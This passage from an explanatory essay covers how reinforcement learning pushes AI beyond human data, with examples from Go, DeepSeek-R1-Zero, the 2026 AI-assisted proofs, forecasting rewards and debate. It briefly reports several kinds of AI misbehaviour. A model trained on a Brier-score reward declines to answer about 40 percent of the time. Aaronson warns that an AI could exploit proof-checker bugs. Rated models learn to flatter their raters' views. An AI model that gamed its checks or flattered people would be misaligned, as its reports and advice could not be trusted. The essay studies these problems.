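With β at 0.5, the probability of "months" rises from 30 to about 76 percent. A correct answer that had almost no probability under the starting model can stay very improbable after training, so the human corpus still affects which answers training can reach.

### Go

The board game Go shows most clearly what reinforcement learning can add, because its rules decide who won and a program can play itself millions of times. DeepMind started building AlphaGo (2016) by training a network to imitate strong human players. From about 160,000 of their games on an internet Go server, the network learned to predict their next move 57 percent of the time. When it played its preferred move without looking ahead, it had a rating of about 1,500, the level of a decent amateur. Fan Hui, the European champion, was rated about 2,900 on the same scale.

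The researchers then had the network play earlier versions of itself, rewarding it only for winning, until it won more than 80 percent of its games against the version trained on human games. They used the improved network's games to train another network to estimate who will win from a given position. The full program combined these estimates with a search through possible continuations. It beat Fan Hui 5–0, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

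The search worked better with moves suggested by the network trained on human games than with moves from the version improved by reinforcement learning. The researchers thought this was because people choose a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) was given the rules of Go but no human games, and it started by playing random moves. Before each move, it searched ahead using its current network, and the network then learned to predict the move the search had chosen and the eventual winner. Christiano's iterated amplification is similar in that it also trains a model to imitate a slower process that uses the model itself. But in Go, the result of each game also corrects the network.

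| Program | Did training use human games? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's network trained on human games, without search | Yes | about 1,500 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

After three days of training, a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

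*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* cites AlphaGo as direct evidence that models can surpass the humans they learn from. AlphaGo used search and self-play to do this. When it only imitated human games, it played much worse than the people it imitated, unlike the chess models that outplayed weak players by avoiding their blunders.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied a similar method to a base language model, giving it problems in mathematics and programming. It rewarded correct final answers and the use of a simple format that separated the reasoning from the answer. It did not first show the model any examples of good reasoning. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scored 71 percent on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, up from 15.6 percent before this training.

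For each problem, training compared the model's own attempts with one another. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

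As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer solutions and began to go back and correct itself. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this "aha moment" as spontaneous self-reflection. Other researchers soon found that the base model already wrote such passages before reinforcement learning. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls, R1-Zero started with everything its base model had learned from human text.

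### Does the training add ability?

That finding raised the question of whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably. Researchers usually try to answer it with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

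pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. A high score at large k (many attempts per problem) therefore means that the model has the ability, but someone still has to pick out the right attempt.

In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. The base models could solve nearly all the problems the trained models could. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did extend what a model could solve.

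One model can be better than another at small k and worse at large k. Suppose a base model is given 100 problems. It solves each of 20 problems on half of its attempts, solves each of another 60 on 2 percent of its attempts, and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is about 11 percent and its pass@256 is about 80 percent. After reinforcement learning, it solves each of 50 problems on 90 percent of its attempts and never solves the others. Its pass@1 has risen to 45 percent, but its pass@256 has fallen to 50 percent.

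Some of the base models' successes may have been luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once. Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand and found that most of the hard problems they examined had at least one valid solution. Xumeng Wen and colleagues then counted an attempt as a success only if a judging model found both its reasoning and its answer correct. By that standard, reinforcement learning improved results on the AIME at every k they tried.

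In a second reply, researchers at NVIDIA argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. Using a method called ProRL, they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of problems that the starting model failed no matter how many times it tried, and the gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. The starting model had already learned from a larger model's written reasoning, so it wasn't a pure base model.

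Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. They taught a model invented functions for altering strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle longer chains than any it had practiced. A model that imitated correct solutions to the same problems did not generalize this way. The rewarded model had learned a general method of combining skills, which is more than joining facts from two authors.

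*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why both sides could be right. Ordinary training reinforces only successful attempts, so a model learns nothing from problems that are slightly too hard for it to solve. The training needs some outside structure to produce the first successes, such as a curriculum that prepares the model on suitable problems before it attempts harder ones. AlphaGo Zero never had this problem because it always played an opponent about as good as itself, so it won about half its games.

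The dispute matters less for a ceiling on output than for a ceiling on ability. In the earlier example of ten disputed questions, the imitator had every right answer but couldn't tell which answers were right. Reinforcement learning can solve that problem when there is a way to check the answers, even if it adds no new ability.

Small improvements can also have large effects on long tasks. As calculated earlier, a model that makes errors in 1 percent of its steps and can't fix them gets through 100 steps about 37 percent of the time. With errors in 10 percent of its steps, it would complete a 100-step proof only about once in 38,000 attempts. Training that cuts the error rate from 10 to 1 percent therefore lets the model prove things it could not have proved in practice before, whether we call this a new ability or better use of an old one.

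### The mathematical results of 2026

For most of the dispute, researchers tested models on problems that people had already solved. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 370 new mathematical results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a report that most of them came from a single prompt.

One result concerns the number of colors needed to color every point of a plane so that no two points one unit apart share a color. Mathematicians knew that the answer was between 5 and 7, and the AI proved that 5 colors aren't enough. It showed that any coloring with 5 colors would imply a better-behaved one, and then that no better-behaved one exists. Earlier mathematicians had studied similar colorings, but nobody had used them to settle the question for all colorings. The computer scientist William Gasarch (2026) says in *Conjectures that I thought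 would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that he at first assumed the AI had searched for a larger version of the network of points that ruled out 4 colors.

Another result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. She told her husband that the proof used "a completely new bizarre code" and was almost impossible to read without AI help, he reports in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). If she is right, the model wrote something no mathematician would have written, so training had also taken it past the ceiling on output.

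The best-known result followed in November. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. It implies very precise estimates of how many primes there are up to any given number. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line. By October AI had proved that no nontrivial zero is more than 3/8 away from the line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts then worked through that proof.

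On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after several independent checkers had accepted it.

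Alpöge contributed a good deal. In a letter that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he steered the work toward combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting. He writes that Claude then far outpaced him. For example, the argument repeatedly applies an operation called a theta lift, and Claude proposed a chain of about √X of these lifts for a sum of length X, a suggestion Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

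Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI couldn't have found the proof without an expert guiding it for months. He may be right about this proof, but expert guidance alone doesn't explain the result, because no expert had been able to supply the missing steps in more than 160 years.

People contributed much less to the ideas behind a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. Given the cost of every possible cable link between a set of towns, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gives a deterministic method, meaning one that makes no random choices, whose running time is proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades, but had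 found only a randomized one that fast and a deterministic one that was very nearly as fast.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes Khanna and colleagues, who write that a version of GPT-6.2 generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention" and that the researchers then verified and simplified the work. He also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation, on the same day.

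These results show that imitating human text doesn't impose a general ceiling on ability. Systems that started from human text have worked out things that no human author knew, including some that had eluded the best mathematicians for decades. The systems still relied heavily on human mathematics. Torres cites a number theorist's view that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

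### How much came from reinforcement learning?

It is harder to say how much of this came from reinforcement learning. Giving the base model and the trained model the same open problems and the same computing time would settle it, but neither company appears to have published that experiment.

The timing suggests that both pretraining and post-training mattered. As explained earlier, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came mostly from post-training. But the groundbreaking mathematics came after its pretraining began improving quickly again with GPT-5.3, according to Don't Worry About the Vase.

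In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki recalls that a project called RLSlow convinced his team in mid-2023 that they could scale up the training of reasoning models. He says this training unlocked pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. He also told The Decoder that reasoning models don't learn to think in a vacuum, and questioned whether pretraining and reasoning training should count as separate stages.

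In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) roughly estimated progress among reasoning models that anyone can download. When their base versions predicted text equally well, scores on a general capabilities index still rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75). So about half of the progress might have come from something other than better prediction. That half includes every improvement in post-training, and Ivanov isn't sure the figure applies to the leading companies' private models.

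Whether a model's ability came mostly from prediction or mostly from rewards matters to someone who wants to simulate an idealized reflector. If it came mostly from prediction, the model might also have unused ability to reason about moral questions, but if it came mostly from rewards, the model might have gained much less in subjects where nobody could reward it.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, expect most future progress to come from learning through rewards. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI is nearing the limit of what it can learn from human data in mathematics, programming and science. They cite DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a proof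 checker.

Silver and Sutton accept a version of the ceiling argument. They write that a model taught to reason by people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one taught by people 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by experimenting, and Silver and Sutton think AI will have to do the same. They expect a similar ceiling when the reward is a person's opinion of a plan before anyone has tried it, because the model can't discover strategies the person underrates. So they want rewards to come from measured consequences, such as exam results or a patient's resting heart rate.

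The 2026 proofs support the view that a model can go beyond human knowledge by making attempts and having them checked. But the models that produced the proofs had also learned from an enormous amount of human text, and OpenAI's pretraining was improving rapidly at the time. Learning from experience seems to have added to what the models learned from human data more than it replaced it.

Sutskever is more doubtful about whether skills learned this way will carry over to other tasks. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models were like an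 extreme version of the first.

He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, apologizes when someone points this out, and then brings back the first. He suggested that reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused, or that companies might choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. He thought the most basic problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

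Some evidence from Go supports this worry. In 2022 researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mainly by playing itself. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games by steering them into a kind of encirclement that KataGo misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. KataGo was far better than any human in the positions it usually encountered, but self-play had rarely produced these encirclements.

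The mathematical results of 2026 go well beyond what models could do when Sutskever spoke, but they don't resolve his doubt, because mathematics is one of the subjects in which models get the most practice with a checker. He also described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man was still articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. A model might likewise become superb at proofs without becoming a better adviser to Ron or Willa.

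### The need for a checkable reward

All these successes relied on a checkable reward. The rules of Go determine who won, the AIME has an answer key, and a proof checker accepts or rejects every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists software tests, physical constraints and simulator scores. Mowshowitz reports that Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". According to *SARL* (2026), this dependence becomes a bottleneck where the right answer is ambiguous.

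The check also has to be extremely reliable, because training generates a huge number of attempts and reinforces whatever passes. Suppose a model finds a correct answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the checker accepts one wrong answer in 1,000. Then about ten of every eleven accepted answers are wrong, and training mostly teaches the model to produce wrong answers that pass. This is partly why DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to score R1-Zero's answers.

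Even Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that an AI trying hard enough could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws to prove something false. To rule this out for Alpöge's proof, the Lean community also used two checkers whose own reliability had been formally proved. Experts still had to confirm that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. People who judge advice about family quarrels have no comparable formal statement to check it against, and they surely approve of bad advice more than once in a thousand times.

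## What could train or test wisdom where there is no answer key?

Some of Ron's judgments eventually get an answer key, because his candidate wins or loses. Developers can ask a model to forecast events and reward it for accuracy once the results come in, so nobody has to decide whether its forecasts sounded wise.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

The usual reward is based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability p that a forecaster gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's true chance is q, the expected score is

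q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when p equals q, so giving an honest probability earns the best (lowest) expected score. In the earlier example of the overconfident political consultants, their forecast of 90 percent has an expected score of 0.33, while the true chance of 60 percent would score 0.24. This reward can therefore teach a model to judge campaigns better than the consultants do.

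In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model in this way on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on the news. On several dates before each result came in, the model searched the news published by then and gave a probability for every possible outcome. All the events came after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorized them. On new questions, training improved its Brier score, summed over the possible outcomes, from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771, only slightly worse than the untrained model.

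Ye and colleagues prove that dividing rewards by their spread, as DeepSeek did, can distort a model's forecasts even when the answer key is perfect. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance of happening and the model's forecasts cluster around 80 percent. A small change in the forecast then affects the score four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the spread removes this difference, so the model learns too little from the times the event doesn't happen, and training pushes its forecasts toward about 94 percent.

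In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 questions from news articles and trained a small model to answer them and state its confidence. When they rewarded only a version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 percent of the time, because a low-confidence guess received little reward even when it was right. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4 percent. Intellectual humility is part of wisdom, but rewarding it can produce a model that often declines to answer.

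### Comparisons with the best human forecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best language models on the ForecastBench test. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events.

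The superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this comparison, though the company has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But a live contest had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026.

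It is less clear that any system forecasts better than people collectively. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price with each market question, so they can do fairly well by repeating it. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 entrants had reliably beaten that price. The models in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) were also less accurate than Polymarket's prices. But the two trained on outcomes would have made about 12 percent by betting against those prices, so their forecasts probably contained information that the prices lacked.

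In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on more than 2,100 resolved questions. The model scored 0.254 on their version of the Brier score, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, which cost about twenty times as much to run. The difference is tiny, and Opus 4.5 is no longer a leading model. The small model's advantage was largest on questions where the betting crowd was undecided, which is where an independent adviser would be most useful.

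### What outcomes leave out

A candidate who hires Ron wants to know what would happen if the campaign were bolder. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, and AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If campaigns usually become bold only when they are already losing, bold campaigns will mostly lose, whether or not boldness hurts them. To study this, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same position with one decision changed.

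Forecasters also have trouble when the past is a poor guide. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that year. A single surprise proves little, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

Much advice also takes decades to prove right or wrong. Developers train forecasters on events since a model's release, usually a period of a few months. Vintage models could extend this period to decades. Developers could ask a model that knows nothing of events after 1930 what would happen by 1980, and reward accurate answers immediately because the outcomes are already known. The model would have to be far more capable than talkie to learn much from this.

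Knowing how choices turn out isn't enough to determine which outcomes are worth having. Suppose a model could tell Willa exactly how two ways of dividing the money would turn out. An equal split would keep the children close, but the eldest would have to give up medical school. An unequal split would let her become a doctor, but her brother would never speak to her again. Willa would still have to choose, and the model would not have learned which choice was better from being rewarded for accurate forecasts.

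### Recognizing advice one couldn't have given

Another possible reward is people's opinion of the advice. This could make a model wiser than its raters, because people often recognize a good answer that they wouldn't have thought of. Willa may never have considered letting one child divide the money and the other choose a share, but she can see at once why it would seem fair, without searching through all the other compromises. An adviser can also point out a fact she has overlooked, which she can then check. Her tacit knowledge also helps her judge the advice, as Cunningham argued.

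A simple model shows how much this could help. Suppose a share p of a model's answers are wise, and that a judge who sees one wise and one unwise answer prefers the wise one with probability c. If the model learns to imitate the winners of randomly chosen pairs, each round of training changes p by

p(1 − p)(2c − 1)

Suppose a judge repeatedly picks the better of two random answers from a model, and the model is trained on the picks after each round. If 20 percent of the answers are wise at first and the judge picks a wise answer over an unwise one 60 percent of the time, the share of wise answers passes 90 percent after 18 rounds. A mediocre judge can therefore train a model to give much better advice than the judge could. But if the judge picks the wise answer only 40 percent of the time, the share falls below 3 percent after ten rounds.

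In practice c won't stay the same, because the model also learns which unwise answers the judge likes. Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, expects this problem to be especially bad for wisdom. People's phrasing often reveals what they already think, so the model can simply agree with them. Vague advice can also earn high ratings because each rater interprets it sensibly, but someone else may then act on a foolish interpretation. Raters also have to score advice immediately, while it usually takes many situations over a long period to find out whether someone's advice was wise.

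Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, asked Americans to rate moral advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. The raters judged the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Their ratings measure how good the advice seemed. If Appiah's advice was better, the raters missed it, and training on their ratings would have made the model worse.

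### When the better answer contradicts the judge

People are most likely to choose the worse answer when the better one conflicts with their values. Willa recognizes a good compromise by comparing it with what she already cares about, such as fairness and her children's affection for each other. If an answer implies that she cares about the wrong things, the same comparison makes it look worse to her.

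Suppose raters in 1930 who disapproved of interracial marriage had compared talkie's verdict against it with an answer that called such marriages as good as any other. Most would have preferred talkie's verdict, so c would have been well below one half, and training would have removed the better answer. Johnson and colleagues, like Qiu and colleagues, worry that aligning AI with today's values could stall moral progress.

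But people sometimes give up a moral opinion, particularly when someone shows them that it conflicts with another of their beliefs. How raters respond to an unwelcome answer may therefore depend on whether the model gives them a reason they can accept.

### Debate between models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to give judges such reasons. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which one won. If exposing a false claim is easier than defending it, a person could judge a debate on a subject they didn't understand, and models would learn to argue for true answers.

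*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about a story they can't read. Two models that had read the story argued for different answers and quoted passages from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help.

The story mattered because a debater could use it to refute a false claim. In a moral debate, the closest equivalent may be the judge's other beliefs. For example, a debater could point out to a judge from 1930 who opposes interracial marriage that he also thinks adults should be free to choose whom they marry. The judge might then change his mind, or he might say that this freedom has exceptions.

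Debate could teach a model what people would accept after hearing the best arguments on both sides, which may be much wiser than their first reactions. But it couldn't teach the model a view that the judge would reject no matter what the debaters said.

### Judging by written principles

A model can also act as its own judge. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and the model criticizes and rewrites its own replies to fit them. A model then picks which of two replies fits the principles better, and its choices serve as rewards. The method made an assistant less harmful without people having to rate how harmful its replies were.

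The main advantage is that a model can apply a principle to millions of cases without getting tired or favoring relatives, as a person might. A principle that everyone's time counts equally might have led Hugh's copies to ask about the pensioners on the bus. But people have to choose the principles, and the model has to interpret them. A model trained on slaveholders' writing could interpret a principle of equality as narrowly as they did, and then approve its own interpretation.

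Developers can also test a model for consistency without an answer key. For example, its probabilities for an event happening and not happening should add up to one. Chandak and colleagues found that training on resolved questions made forecasts about events as late as 2028 considerably more consistent, before anyone knew whether those forecasts were correct. A similar test could catch contradictory answers, such as that a father made a binding promise and that he owes nothing, but not answers that consistently undervalue pensioners' time.

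### Imitating people judged wise

Leong doubts that ratings can teach wisdom, and would prefer to fine-tune a separate model to imitate each of several people the developers consider wise. If one of these people is alive, developers can check the imitation by asking her whether she would give a certain answer, whereas it may take years to find out whether the answer is good. She can also answer the questions on which the model is least certain, and reconsider views that seem to contradict each other.

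The quality of these models depends on who agrees to take part. Leong suggests ways to go further, such as giving the simulated advisers new information, letting them debate, or using iterated amplification. The real advisers might also become wiser by consulting their models, and then give the models better examples. Leong would keep the advisers separate because good principles can conflict. Warren Buffett may be wise about getting rich, and the Dalai Lama about spiritual life, but mixing their advice could produce something worse than either.

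Leong admits that these are quick assessments, and he reports no experiment. The developers also have to recognize wisdom when they choose the advisers. A developer in 1913 would probably have chosen people admired at the time, some of whom supported compulsory sterilization.

*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* objects that wise intuitions are easy to state but hard to justify, so others have to take them on faith. It recommends AI that reasons carefully from widely shared moral intuitions, as the philosopher Peter Singer does, over AI that offers insights like the Dalai Lama's. A judge could then check an argument for faulty steps instead of just accepting or rejecting its conclusion. But some good judgment may be impossible to spell out, including much of what Willa knows about her children.

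### Wisdom that nobody worked out

Rudolf Laine won the largest prize in a competition that also gave Leong an award, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Laine argues that much of wisdom is the stored results of past search. A wise person reuses solutions that others have already found, often without knowing why they work, instead of comparing many options on the spot as a clever person does.

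Some of these solutions came from generations of trial and error. The Fuegians of South America made arrows in 14 steps with seven tools, a process no single person invented. In Fiji, taboos kept pregnant women from eating shark, which contains chemicals that can cause birth defects, though nobody who followed the taboos knew about the chemicals.

A corpus can record customs that are wiser than any of the people who followed them, which is a problem for the ceiling argument. Groups of AI systems might also develop such customs, and much faster, because developers can copy a successful system immediately, while people take months to learn from one another.

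But trial and error favors whatever helps a custom survive, which isn't always good for the people who follow it. A rule that gives the eldest child most of the inheritance might last for centuries because it keeps farms in one piece, however unfair it is to the other children. Even a useful custom can become harmful when conditions change. So anyone using trial and error to produce wisdom has to decide which results count as success.

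### Training the choice of strategy

Johnson and colleagues propose rewarding a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Developers usually train a model on its outputs, so it may learn to make the decisions a wise person would make without learning how such a person reaches them. It could then fail in an unfamiliar situation, where it has no decision to copy.

One of their proposals rewards a model only if both its stated strategy and its answer are right, so a lucky guess earns nothing. With Daphne's patient, the model would have to recognize that a junior colleague knows more about the case, and then choose the right treatment. Another proposal trains the model first to recognize when a strategy such as intellectual humility is appropriate, and then to carry it out.

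Both proposals need someone to decide which strategy is right. Johnson and colleagues suggest judging a strategy by whether a wise person would use it, or by whether people accept the model's explanation. These standards have the same limits as imitation and ratings, although the limits may be less strict here. Many people know that they should consult someone better informed but don't, so a model that always followed the strategies people endorse could be wiser than nearly all of them.

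For testing, Johnson and colleagues propose giving models detailed new dilemmas and having experts score the reasoning on criteria set in advance. A model could learn to use phrases that earn points, so a high score would be only moderate evidence of wisdom. They accept that no advance test can replace real-world experience, and recommend introducing such systems slowly. They also ask, without answering, how people would know if an AI became wiser than any human.

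### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

These signals would matter less if training on mathematics and code also improved a model's judgment elsewhere. Forecasting provides some evidence that it does. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialized forecasting systems, although the general models may also have been trained to forecast. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says he doubted in 2025 that language models could compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, partly because they seemed bad at producing new insights. Now that they can solve important open problems in mathematics, he thinks they are close. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but the contest results support his view.

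The forecasting models that Chandak and colleagues trained also became better calibrated on factual and scientific questions unrelated to the news. Training on one subject can therefore bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy on another, and such calibration is a modest but useful part of wisdom.

A test of research judgment provides evidence on the other side. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Random guessing would match or beat that model about one time in 25.

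Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Two scored near chance, and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Days later, Khanna and colleagues credited a version of GPT-6.2 with the main ideas for their spanning-tree algorithm. A model can apparently solve a hard problem without being good at judging which research is worth doing.

However, the labels are experts' opinions. A model with better judgment than the experts would sometimes disagree with them, and the test would count each disagreement as a mistake. There is little reason to think this explains the low scores, but to rule it out, researchers would have to carry out both proposals in each pair and wait to see which one led to something useful.
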